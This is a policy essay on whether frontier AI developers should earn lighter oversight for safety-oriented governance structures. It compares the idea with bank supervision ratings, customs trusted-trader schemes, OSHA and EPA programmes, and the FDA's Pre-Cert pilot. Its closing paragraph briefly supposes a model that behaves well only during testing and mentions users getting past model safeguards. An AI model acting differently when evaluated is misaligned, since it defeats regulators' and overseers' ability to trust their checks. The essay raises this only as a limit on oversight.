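Discounts on fines create a similar problem. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) finds that when deterrence is weak and harmful misconduct is profitable, cutting penalties for companies that have compliance programmes or report themselves can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable. In the example above, a 50 percent discount on the fine would raise the necessary value of L from 30 to 40. The EU rule that gives providers credit for their code commitments when the Commission sets a fine carries some of this risk.

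If status depends on corporate structure alone, the threat of losing it deters a developer only from changing that structure. Suppose a developer qualifies because a trust elects most of its directors, and the status is worth 1,000. If inspectors catch the developer skipping a required safety test, it keeps its status because the trust still elects most of the directors. In the inequality, L is therefore zero for this violation and the expected cost is back to 4, so the developer skips the test.

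A regulator gains leverage over a company's conduct only if it can withdraw the status for misconduct, much as a bank that loses its good rating also loses its longer interval between examinations. But then the relief depends partly on conduct, and it isn't obvious what the structural condition adds. A regulator could give the same revocable status to any developer with a good record, whatever its structure, and Google would have as much to lose as Anthropic.

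Evidence from pollution control suggests that this sort of leverage can be powerful. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of industrial plants whose regulator can designate them as high-priority violators. They calculate that without such escalation, pollution damages would be 164 percent higher if fines stayed the same, or fines would have to be 519 percent higher to keep damages the same. These figures come from a model, not from ending a real scheme, and they concern a status that a plant acquires through its violations, regardless of how its board is structured.

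However, Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result need not hold when firms have different compliance costs that the regulator doesn't know, as is surely the case for frontier developers. Heyes and Rickman explain the original puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency may tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. An AI regulator could make such bargains without creating any official status.

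The status probably also needs to be worth money. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for breaking water pollution rules cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds on average in the following year, including its effect on other firms. They detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. The threat of losing a seal of approval might therefore deter very little if the developer would lose no revenue as a result.

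### Responsive regulation

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that their proposal could be a variant of Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation. The core of that approach is tit for tat, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, punishes a company that abuses its trust, and returns to cooperation once the company reforms. The political scientist John Scholz had already used game theory to work out this strategy for regulators. His *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* explains that cooperation requires firms to care enough about future dealings with the regulator to pass up a quick gain from evasion, which in Harrington's terms means that L has to be large.

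Ayres and Braithwaite reached the same strategy from a less cynical view of business. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections of nursing homes, where some managers agreed to costly improvements even though they faced almost no risk of punishment. Others cared mainly about money, and many had mixed motives that shifted from one encounter to the next. Profit-minded managers exploit a regulator that only persuades. But relying only on punishment insults the conscientious managers and loses their goodwill.

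The regulator therefore needs a range of sanctions, which Ayres and Braithwaite draw as a pyramid. It rises from persuasion, where most enforcement takes place, through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and suspension of a licence to its permanent loss. An agency whose only sanction is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, can hardly ever use it, and companies know this.

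The same holds for an all-or-nothing regulatory status. If the regulator withdraws it only half the time after catching a violation, L in the earlier example must be 60 instead of 30. The regulator's threat would be more credible if it could first restore inspections, then full reporting, and only then cancel the status.

Governance-contingent relief fits this approach less well than McDonnell and Rozenshtein imply. Under tit for tat, every company starts with the benefit of the doubt and keeps it by behaving well, so a trust or a nonprofit parent brings no initial advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite warn against deciding in advance which companies are beyond persuasion, and a regulator that lists preferred structures makes that kind of judgement from a company's charter. In McDonnell and Rozenshtein's most restrictive option, a regulator could revoke a developer's federal charter for sufficiently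 unsafe behaviour, but they describe no such trigger for their lighter rules.

Braithwaite himself became sceptical of rewards, and argues in *Rewards and regulation* (2002) that punishment is generally more useful to regulators because companies tend to game rewards. Rewards can work at the bottom of the pyramid if the regulator can measure performance easily and openly, and if the company is weak compared with the regulator and cannot subvert the system. Frontier developers meet none of these conditions. Braithwaite does find praise and letters of recognition fairly consistently useful. This is in tension with Shimshack and Ward's null result for non-monetary sanctions, although a company may value praise without fearing a reprimand.

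Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports to the pyramid of sanctions. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's summary of the approach, describes encouraging industry leaders to raise their own standards and then pull the laggards up after them. A developer with an unusually strong safety board might deserve that encouragement, but the regulator can give it without inspecting the developer less.

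Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collect the main criticisms of the pyramid, and several apply especially strongly to AI. Gradual escalation may be inappropriate where a violation could be catastrophic, because the regulator may need to start near the top. Some regulators deal with a company too rarely for tit for tat to develop. Competition often shapes a company's behaviour more than its regulator does, which fairly describes the race between frontier developers. And when several agencies share responsibility, a company may not know whose warnings to take seriously.

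Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a company bent on profit, but they expect most regulatory relationships to continue. A frontier developer does meet its regulators repeatedly, at each release or audit, but a single violation could do more damage than any later loss of status could make up for.

Baldwin and Black report an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that responsive regulation can be unfair, because a cooperative company may be treated leniently after causing widespread harm while an uncooperative one is punished for a minor breach. The objection is stronger against relief based on structure, because a company could receive leniency without either cooperating or avoiding harm.

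A regulator that cooperates closely with a company may also be captured and come to serve it. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal place in the process so that they can watch both sides. Baldwin and Black note doubts about whether such groups would represent the public, and whether trust could survive in a legal system as adversarial as America's. Still, the public has no power to enforce the corporate structures themselves, and an outside group with the right to challenge a developer's status would fill that gap.

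## Banks: lighter supervision for a good rating

Bank regulators in the United States already grant privileges that a firm can earn and then lose. Examiners grade every insured bank, partly on how well its directors and managers run it. With a good grade, a smaller bank can go longer between examinations, and a company that owns large banks can expand into other businesses. This is a close precedent for lighter regulation based on a company's governance, but the grade depends on how well the board does its job, not on who elected it.

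### How examiners grade a bank

Several federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, share bank supervision with the states. They all use a rating system called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component gets a grade from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The bank also gets a composite grade on the same scale, but this grade is not an average of the six.

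*The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) describes the process. A team of examiners visits the bank, questions its staff and assesses each of the six areas. The examiners discuss their findings with senior managers and sometimes with the board. The regulator then sends the bank a letter explaining its grades and what the bank should fix. Outsiders do not see the examiners' report, so a good grade can hardly give the public false reassurance, though it can still falsely reassure the supervisor.

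The management grade covers board oversight, pay policies, audit and internal controls, according to Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*. Examiners also consider whether managers act on the recommendations of auditors and supervisors, so two banks with identical bylaws and committees can get different grades. Under the rating framework, examiners are to give management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating. The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had influenced the composite more than any other component did (Federal Register, 2026).

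### What a good grade is worth

Federal law requires an on-site examination at least once every 12 months. Under the rules in force from 2007, as Rezende and Wu set them out, a bank could go up to 18 months if it met six conditions:

- assets of less than $500 million, a limit that had started at $100 million in 1992
- ample capital, including at least 10 percent of its assets after weighting them for risk
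- a management grade of 1 or 2
- a composite grade of 1 or 2
- no change of control in the previous 12 months
- no formal enforcement action in force

A bank must be well managed to qualify, but even an excellent board does not make up for thin capital. The condition about control is also useful because it stops a new owner from inheriting the trust the previous owner earned.

The other privilege is for holding companies, which own banks. A holding company that qualifies as a financial holding company may also enter businesses such as insurance and securities underwriting, as long as it stays "well managed". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Federal Reserve applies this statutory term to large firms through a separate rating system, which grades capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The two satisfactory grades are "broadly meets expectations" and "conditionally meets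 expectations", and the two deficient grades are "deficient-1" and the more serious "deficient-2". Until late 2025, a firm with a single deficient grade lost its well-managed status. A firm without that status faces limits on acquisitions and some activities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Makes It Easier for Banks to Get ‘Well Managed’ Rating* (2025).

A good grade lets these large firms expand, but examiners still monitor them throughout the year. In terms of Harrington's model, the privilege gives a firm more to lose without lowering the chance that the regulator catches it breaking the rules. The grades also matter commercially, and the agencies' notice cites research in which banks' lending grew substantially more slowly after a downgrade.

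### What happens when examiners come less often

Regulators deliberately examine riskier banks more often, so comparing frequently examined banks with rarely examined ones would be misleading. Rezende and Wu avoided this problem by comparing banks just above and below the size limit. For example, when the limit was $250 million, banks with $240 million and $260 million in assets were otherwise much alike, but only the smaller banks could go 18 months between examinations.

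Rezende and Wu studied American commercial banks from 1994 to 2012, keeping only those that met the other five conditions. Banks just under the size limit went an average of 98 days longer between examinations than banks just over it. Because the limit moved from $250 million to $500 million, they could subtract the effects of anything else that happens to banks of those sizes. They then estimated what would change if examiners came 100 days sooner.

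| Measure | Effect of examining 100 days sooner | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 1.68 percentage points higher | About 12% |
| Share of loans not performing | 0.64 points lower | About 1% |
| Share of loans written off | 0.09 points lower | About 0.4% |
| Provisions for losses, as a share of loans | 0.16 points lower | About 0.4% |

Every bank in this sample had a good rating and would have qualified for the longer cycle if it was small enough. More frequent examinations still improved their loans, so examinations were useful even for well-rated banks. Lending margins did not change significantly. Rezende and Wu suggest that examiners steer banks towards safer loans or help them recognise risky ones. The gain in profit had disappeared three years later, but non-performing loans were still 0.43 points lower.

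The estimated effect on bad loans is more than half the average level, which is large enough to warrant some caution. It was smaller, at 0.42 points, among nationally chartered banks, which only one agency examines. William Emmons of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis objected to the study's title. In his response to an early draft, *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (2012), he pointed out that its evidence concerns community banks and cannot be generalised to large ones. Rezende and Wu accept that their results may not apply far from the size limits. They also measured loan losses, not bank failures, and did not weigh the benefits against the cost of the extra visits.

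A much larger reduction in supervision happened by accident. In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent them out as mortgages. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions. Examinations fell by 28 percent, and many lasted less than a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

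*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered institutions in this district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Both groups had to follow the same rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation. Institutions that lost their supervisors put more of their assets into commercial property, construction and similar ventures. The increase averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points and exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

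Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated the figure. Excluding these devices, capital fell by about 1 percent of assets. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the lapse in supervision caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The extra risk-taking stopped growing in 1986, when other districts lent about 250 staff for a six-week wave of examinations.

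Two comparisons suggest that the region's dependence on oil does not explain the extra risk-taking. Institutions in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although oil mattered little in either state. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not change their behaviour. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions.

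This study is closer to a test of removing supervision than of reducing it for firms a regulator trusts. The institutions had also just gained the power to make riskier investments, and many had very little capital left to lose. Skipping a few reviews would probably do less harm. But in one of the study's checks, institutions with more capital increased their risk by as much as those with less, which is directly relevant to lighter supervision of firms that look sound.

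Neither study covers the largest commercial banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* partly fills that gap. It compares banks that get more attention from supervisors because they rank among the largest in their region with similar banks that get less. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and were less volatile, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less profit. Some older research points the other way. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine's conclusion that in most countries, strengthening supervisors' official powers harmed banking and increased corruption in lending. That finding is about supervisors' powers, not how often they visit, and Levine made an exception for the countries with the best political institutions.

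### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its holding company had about $212 billion in assets and had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank had put large, mostly uninsured deposits into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The following record comes from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision.

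| Date | Supervisors' findings on governance | Management grade |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management still needs "significant efforts" | 2 |
| April 2020 | The risk function is immature and lacks authority and resources | 2 |
| May 2021 | Managers react to problems and do not anticipate them | 2 |
| November 2021 | A new team reports six problems with liquidity and considers a downgrade | 2 |
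| May 2022 | The board, risk programme and internal audit all need immediate attention | 2 |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank | 3 |

The downgrade in August 2022 was the bank's first since at least 2017. It also lowered the composite rating to 3, and the holding company received a deficient-1 rating for governance and controls. Supervisors then began drafting an agreement that would have committed the company to fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. The bank then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

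Examiners had therefore seen many of the governance problems years before they changed the grade. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, attributes the delay partly to the bank's strong profits. Supervisors treated the good results as offsetting the weaknesses, which had not yet caused losses.

The old grade also made a downgrade harder. In late 2021 the new team considered rating governance as deficient, but officials decided the evidence was too thin to overturn a satisfactory grade only a few months old. They postponed the rating by six months to gather more evidence. Staff told the reviewers that policymakers had come to expect supervisors, not banks, to carry the burden of proof.

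A good grade also made examiners less likely to find evidence against it. The bank's liquidity had the top grade of 1 until 2021, which is partly why examiners gave it only a light review each year. When specialists examined it thoroughly that autumn, they found basic flaws. Supervisors had also spent fewer hours on the bank between 2017 and 2019, while it was growing quickly. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision by at least three years.

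Supervisors did not enforce even the structural requirement to have a chief risk officer, which anyone can check. The bank's chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the post stayed empty until December. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

In a separate review, the Federal Reserve's inspector general likewise found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but did not lower its composite rating until August 2022, and that their approach had not kept pace with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

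The case still offers some support for judging governance. In August 2022 examiners gave the holding company the highest available grade for capital and a satisfactory one for liquidity. They rated only governance deficient, and that rating was the best warning of the three. But it came too late, because the bank already held the securities that caused the damage. Losing well-managed status limits a firm's expansion but doesn't undo its past purchases.

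### A lower bar for "well managed"

On 5 November 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to relax the test, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm. A large firm can now have one deficient-1 grade and still count as well managed. It still loses that status if it has two deficient-1 grades or a single deficient-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025) presents the change as a way to recognise firms with enough financial and operational strength to stay safe. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Updates to Its Large Financial Institutions LFI Supervisory Ratings*, staff had told the board that about 47 percent of large firms were not well managed under the old test, although the vast majority had enough capital and sound liquidity. Staff expected the number to drop from 17 of the 36 firms to 7, according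 to Particle News' *Fed Finalizes Overhaul of Large Bank Ratings*. The old test may well have been too strict, since nearly half of large firms failed it and most of those were financially sound. The results also show that examiners were willing to withhold "well managed" status, which is rare in schemes that reward firms for good conduct.

Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Barr (2025) objected that the proposed change would treat firms that were not well managed as though they were. He argued that banks would have less reason to fix serious problems, and that unsound firms could expand in ways that put consumers and the financial system at risk. In a second statement in November, Barr (2025) added that the board was weakening capital standards and stress tests for large banks at the same time.

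Silicon Valley Bank's holding company would have kept its well-managed status under the new rule. Its August 2022 grades were deficient-1 for governance and satisfactory for capital and liquidity. Under the old rule, it lost that status almost seven months before the bank failed.

In May 2026 the agencies proposed a similar change to CAMELS. Examiners would no longer give management special consideration in the composite rating. They would generally need to find that poor risk management caused a material financial risk before grading management 3 or worse for it, though they could still give a low grade for serious breaches of the law. The agencies would also drop the instruction to consider whether managers respond to auditors and supervisors. The comment period closed on 17 August.

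The agencies want grades to reflect financial risk more than paperwork. Banking Dive reports that Jonathan Gould, who heads one of the agencies, complained that management grades have repeated faults already counted under other components. But the agencies concede that banks may neglect risk controls that no longer affect their grades. They also cite research showing that the existing ratings contain information about bank failures that balance sheets do not. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) summarises several comment letters, including one warning that the proposal could replace examiners' foresight with a lagging indicator.

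What happened at Silicon Valley Bank suggests that this worry is justified. When supervisors downgraded its management rating in 2022, they still thought its finances were satisfactory and did not believe its safety was under threat. The proposed standard would have made that downgrade harder to defend.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The longer examination cycle is for small banks, whose failure does limited damage. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year, whatever their grades. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's main example instead eases reviews for leading developers. An AI regulator that followed the banking model would keep reviewing frontier developers closely and offer them a different reward, such as faster permission to expand. However, a developer's most dangerous form of expansion may be releasing a more capable model, which a regulator would want to review.

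The requirement that a bank has had no recent change of control would be easier to adopt. A developer that restructured or gained a new controlling owner could lose its relief until the regulator had seen how the new arrangement worked. A regulator could also copy the practice of requiring several conditions to be met together, so that a well-run board could not make up for weak safety measures.

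Regulators would have much less evidence for grading AI companies. Rezende and Wu had more than 7,500 banks to compare, and they still had to rely on a quirk in the rules to detect the effect of examinations. With only about five leading American developers, an AI regulator could not run such a study to find out whether its lighter reviews were doing harm. Bankers and examiners have also seen many banks fail and know that thin capital and bad loans are warning signs. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to show which board practices or test results precede them. The banking agencies that now want to rely less on judgements of management can use financial measures instead, but an AI regulator has no equally proven measures to use.

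Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Federal bank regulators had more than 10,000 people working on supervision and related tasks in 2010, and no American agency has a standing corps of examiners for AI developers. But the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had 15 full-time members at the end of 2022, so teams of that size for five developers would need only 75 people. Finding people with the right expertise would be harder than paying them. The savings and loan supervisors took about two years to rebuild their staff after the move to Dallas, even though other people already knew how to do the job.

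An AI regulator would also have to withdraw relief faster than the Federal Reserve did. Nine months passed between the new team's first serious doubts about Silicon Valley Bank's governance and the downgrade, and a developer could release several models in that time. The delay arose partly because the bank kept its satisfactory grade until supervisors could prove it wrong. If relief instead expired after a short period unless the developer showed again that it qualified, the regulator would not have to act to end it.

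## Trusted traders and other programmes that inspect approved firms less

Bank examiners eventually visit every bank, however well it scores, but customs officers can't open every container and have to decide whose cargo to leave unopened. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), under which companies that secure their supply chains to CBP's standard face fewer examinations at the border.

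The programme had almost 11,000 members as of August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2023, members accounted for more than half of American cargo imports by value.

### How an importer earns the status

An importer applies online, assesses the risks in its supply chain and writes a "security profile" describing its precautions. It must also have a history of moving cargo internationally. The governing statute, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires the assessment to cover business partners, containers, physical security and access, personnel, procedures, training and information technology. CBP sets detailed criteria for these areas. For example, an importer must have written procedures for how its staff control seals and attach them to loaded containers,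 and its CTPAT contact must regularly update senior managers on audits.

These criteria cover internal procedures and conduct, but CBP doesn't ask who elects the importer's directors or whether the importer is a public benefit corporation.

CBP compares the profile with its criteria and checks the company's record of customs violations. If both are acceptable, it certifies the company, normally within 90 days. CBP doesn't visit the company's sites until validation, which should follow within a year of certification where practicable and again at least every four years.

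GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes a typical validation. A CBP specialist gives the company 30 days' notice, researches its business and discusses with its managers which sites to visit, including foreign ones. The visit lasts between 4 and 12 hours. The company explains its risks and precautions, and the specialist asks questions and gathers evidence of weaknesses. Because the company has a month to prepare, the visit is better at finding missing precautions than at showing how staff behave on an ordinary day.

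Importers receive more as CBP learns more about them.

| Tier | What the importer has shown | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its paperwork and customs record are acceptable | A limited cut in its cargo's risk score |
| 2 | A specialist has confirmed that it meets the criteria | A lower score, fewer examinations, priority when CBP searches cargo |
| 3 | It has kept up security beyond the criteria | Further cuts in score and examinations, faster release of cargo |

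The risk score comes from a computer system that rates every arriving shipment. A lower score makes an examination less likely, but an officer may still examine any member's shipment for any reason. The statute caps the reduction in Tier 1 members' scores at 20 percent of CBP's high-risk threshold. In an early set of answers to importers, CBP said that members were six times less likely than non-members to face a security examination and four times less likely to face a trade examination.

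CBP may withdraw some or all of these benefits if a member's security falls short, but it doesn't have to. If the member knowingly gave false information during validation, CBP must suspend or expel it. Members can appeal in either case.

The European Union's counterpart, authorised economic operator status, depends more on the company as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*, an applicant needs a clean customs and tax history, good record-keeping and financial solvency. Depending on the type of status, it also needs professional competence or adequate security. In return, it gets fewer physical and document checks, and all member states recognise the status.

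The EU is now adding a more generous status, the "trust and check trader". In some cases, these traders will be able to release their own goods without any active customs intervention, according to the Council of the EU's *Modernising the EU customs union*. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, says they must give customs access to the electronic systems that record their compliance and the movement of their goods. Officers will therefore inspect fewer of their goods but see much more of their data. The reform entered into force in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026), but will take years to roll out, so there is no evidence yet on whether exchanging inspections for data works.

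### Two decades of audits

GAO has audited the American programme repeatedly, and its early reports concerned companies that received benefits before CBP had verified them. By November 2004 CBP had certified 4,153 companies but validated only 409, about 10 percent, according to GAO's 2005 report. The others were already eligible for full benefits based on what they had written about themselves.

CBP responded by introducing the tiers, and by the end of 2007 it had validated 79 percent of certified members. However, the tiers applied only to importers, which made up 48 percent of the membership. Trucking companies, customs brokers and other members still received all their benefits when they were certified, because CBP could not identify any further benefits to offer them.

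The 2008 audit also found weaknesses in the visits. Specialists recorded their findings on an electronic form that filled in "no" by default, so a reader couldn't tell whether a "no" meant a precaution was missing or the specialist had skipped the question. CBP considered it impractical to test members' security directly, but didn't require specialists to use the results of members' own audits instead. It also had no system for checking that companies made the improvements specialists recommended.

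GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) found that CBP could not tell how far members were getting the benefits it had advertised, because its data on examinations and processing times were unreliable. The data had probably been unreliable since CBP began compiling them in 2012. CBP worked on the problem for two years, and GAO closed its recommendation on the issue in 2019.

CBP has made much less progress on measuring whether members are more secure. GAO called for measures of results in 2005 and again in 2008. In January 2026, GAO reported that CBP still had no plan that included such measures and had not published a strategic plan for the programme since November 2004. The law also requires CBP to review its security criteria every year, but CBP last updated them in 2020 and could not document any review since. GAO suggested that with proper measures, CBP might find that members' involvement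 in incidents had not improved and that it should not be lowering their risk scores.

### What the seizures show

The 2026 audit has the best available figures on members' behaviour. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, mostly seizures of counterfeit goods, drugs and other prohibited items. Members were involved in about 2,200 of them, or 1 percent. Only 480 members, about 4 percent, were involved in any incident.

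Members' 1 percent share of incidents is misleadingly low for companies that carry about half of imports by value. Express delivery companies accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, so the total mostly reflects small parcels rather than container cargo. Excluding those incidents, members' share could be as high as 5 percent. The count of members' incidents also leaves out those that CBP's field offices found or that members reported themselves.

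A more basic problem is that CBP can only seize what it finds, and it examines members' cargo less often. Suppose members smuggled as often as everyone else, but CBP examined their cargo one-sixth as often and chose shipments at random. It would then record one-sixth as many seizures per member shipment, and members would look far safer than they were. CBP actually targets its examinations, so the distortion is hard to calculate. CBP would need to examine random samples of members' and non-members' cargo at the same rate to measure it.

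The figures are more useful for judging how CBP treats members after an incident. Its guidance requires staff to analyse every incident involving a member, work out who was at fault and decide on a penalty. Staff completed 35 of these analyses in five years, covering less than 2 percent of the incidents. GAO counted 166 suspensions and removals, equal to about 35 percent of the members involved, although about 30 of the records appeared to be duplicates.

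One air carrier's record shows how slow CBP can be to act against a trusted firm. In September 2021 CBP seized prescription medication linked to the carrier and noted that it would not analyse the incident, but gave no reason. The carrier was involved in another 37 incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and a new incident occurred the same day. By the end of September the carrier had been involved in 76 incidents since its reinstatement, and GAO found no further action against it.

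The carrier may have been an unwitting victim in many of these cases, because smugglers use other people's aircraft. CBP officials also say they try to help members fix problems before punishing them, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise. But regulators are supposed to turn to sanctions when persuasion fails, and CBP had no written criteria for deciding when it had failed.

CBP also hadn't planned for the staff time needed to deal with members' incidents, partly because, its officials said, they did not expect members to be involved in any. Membership had given the agency false reassurance, leading officials to assume what they were supposed to check. Staffing has not kept up with membership. In 2025 CTPAT had 157 employees for almost 11,000 members. It had about as many security specialists in 2007, when it had certified fewer than 8,000 members.

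### Safe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 for worksites with exemplary safety systems. OSHA reviews each site before admitting it and then exempts it from routine inspections, but still inspects after a death, a serious accident or a formal complaint. By 2009 the programmes covered more than 2,200 worksites and 800,000 workers, according to EHS Today, a trade magazine.

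GAO's 2009 audit, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, examined how OSHA responded to worker deaths at approved sites. Workers died at 30 of these sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and OSHA's files on those sites contained no record of any action by the regional staff who ran the programmes. Inspectors had found violations related to the deaths at some of the sites, including seven serious violations at one, but GAO found that sites that no longer met the definition of exemplary had stayed in the programmes.

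Deaths at thirty of some 2,000 approved sites don't prove that those sites were more dangerous than others. OSHA would have needed a reliable comparison with similar workplaces outside the programmes, and it had none. After an earlier GAO report, it had hired consultants to study the programmes' effect on injury rates, but GAO judged the results unreliable because of design flaws and a low response rate. OSHA officials accepted this and had not planned another evaluation.

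The share of member sites with fewer than 100 workers also grew, from 28 percent in 2003 to 39 percent in 2008, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009). Injury records are a less reliable guide to safety at small sites. If a typical workplace has four injuries a year for every 100 workers, a 50-worker site that is no safer than average would expect two, but would have about a 14 percent chance of having none.

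OSHA reacted faster than CBP. In August 2009 its acting head, Jordan Barab, in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, ordered regional offices to change how they ran the programmes. According to ISHN, another trade publication, GAO had asked for three things: records of what regional staff do after deaths and serious injuries, controls to make the regions follow the same policies, and goals and measures for the programmes. The first two would help OSHA remove a bad site, but only the third would help show whether exempting good sites from inspections is safe.

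### Environmental leaders

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar idea with factories and other facilities. Its Performance Track programme, launched in 2000, admitted facilities that had an environmental management system, a good compliance record, a plan to report their performance to the public and commitments to do better than the law required. Members became a low priority for routine inspections and had to file some reports less often.

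In 2007 EPA's inspector general checked a sample of 30 members and found that only two had met all of their commitments. The targets were voluntary, so missing one didn't break the law, and facilities that set themselves ambitious targets will miss more of them. Most of the sampled members had made progress, and most did better than their industry's average on compliance and toxic releases. But some did worse, even though the programme presented its members as environmental leaders.

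EPA ended Performance Track in 2009, early in the Obama administration. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash reviewed the programme in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014). They found no good evidence that its members were the top performers EPA said they were. Members differed from comparable facilities mainly in being keener to engage with government and their communities.

Spence's theory would predict this when joining is no harder for firms that pollute more. Performance Track required paperwork, meetings and publicity, which are easy for a company that enjoys dealing with officials, whether or not it pollutes less. The reward was also small, so facilities that disliked such work had little reason to apply even if they were clean. A safety-oriented structure could select AI companies in the same way. A developer with a large policy staff and an interest in public engagement would find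 it easier to design a trust that regulators like, and regulators might mistake its skill in dealing with them for caution.

### Approving the software maker

The closest parallel to AI is a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme for medical software. The FDA normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, which suits a hip implant better than software updated every few weeks. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would appraise each company's culture and its record of developing, testing and monitoring software. An approved company could then release lower-risk software without prior review and get a faster review for riskier products. It would have to keep collecting data on how its software performed in use.

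Pre-Cert would have gone well beyond the other programmes by replacing some prior approvals. CTPAT and OSHA reduce inspections but leave the underlying rules unchanged. On the scale set out earlier, replacing prior approval does the most damage if the regulator has misjudged the firm.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without adopting the model, mainly for legal reasons. The laws on medical devices require the FDA to judge whether each device is safe and effective, and it concluded that it could not fully implement the new approach without new powers from Congress. During the pilot it had to work within existing procedures for reviewing products, so it had few products to try the approach on. The pilot therefore produced little evidence that a good appraisal of a company predicts good software, though it did not show that approving companies is unsafe either.

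An AI regulator would not necessarily face the same legal obstacle, since Congress could write company-level approval into a new law. But it would still lack the evidence that the FDA lacked. After five years with nine willing companies, the FDA had not been able to establish which features of a software maker make its next product safe.

### How much of this works for AI

CTPAT, the OSHA programmes and Performance Track have the same basic design. The agency approves a firm based on its procedures and record, checks it occasionally afterwards, and can correct a mistake when something countable happens, such as a drug seizure, an injury or an illegal discharge. The audits show that agencies often neglect the last step. But GAO could criticise CBP over the air carrier only because somebody had recorded more than 100 incidents.

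AI meets the condition about procedures fairly well. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will require annual audits of whether large developers follow them. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, just as a customs specialist can check whether an importer controls its seals. A trust that elects directors is harder to audit, because it may go for years without a decision that tests it.

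A clean record is much weaker evidence about an AI developer than about an importer. If thorough checks of 10,000 shipments find no violations, customs can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.03 percent of the importer's shipments are bad. For a developer that has released 20 models without a serious accident, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 14 percent per release. Even that figure assumes that the next model will resemble the last 20, although new frontier models are built to do more than earlier ones.

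Spot checks are also less reliable when there are few cases. Suppose an importer makes 1,000 shipments a year, ten of them contain contraband and customs examines a random 5 percent. The chance of catching at least one is about 40 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. Customs will probably discover that it was wrong to trust the importer, and the shipments it missed in the meantime will usually have done limited harm. Suppose instead that a developer releases five models, one of them is dangerous and the regulator tests one at random. The regulator has an 80 percent chance of missing the dangerous model, and it may not get another chance to find it.

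Some AI failures can be counted, such as users getting past a model's safeguards, criminals using it for fraud, and outsiders stealing data. A regulator could require developers to report these events, and a rising count would be a good reason to suspend relief. But the regulator may not learn much from them about the catastrophes that McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry about. A developer could be excellent at stopping fraud and still misjudge a model that behaves well only during testing.

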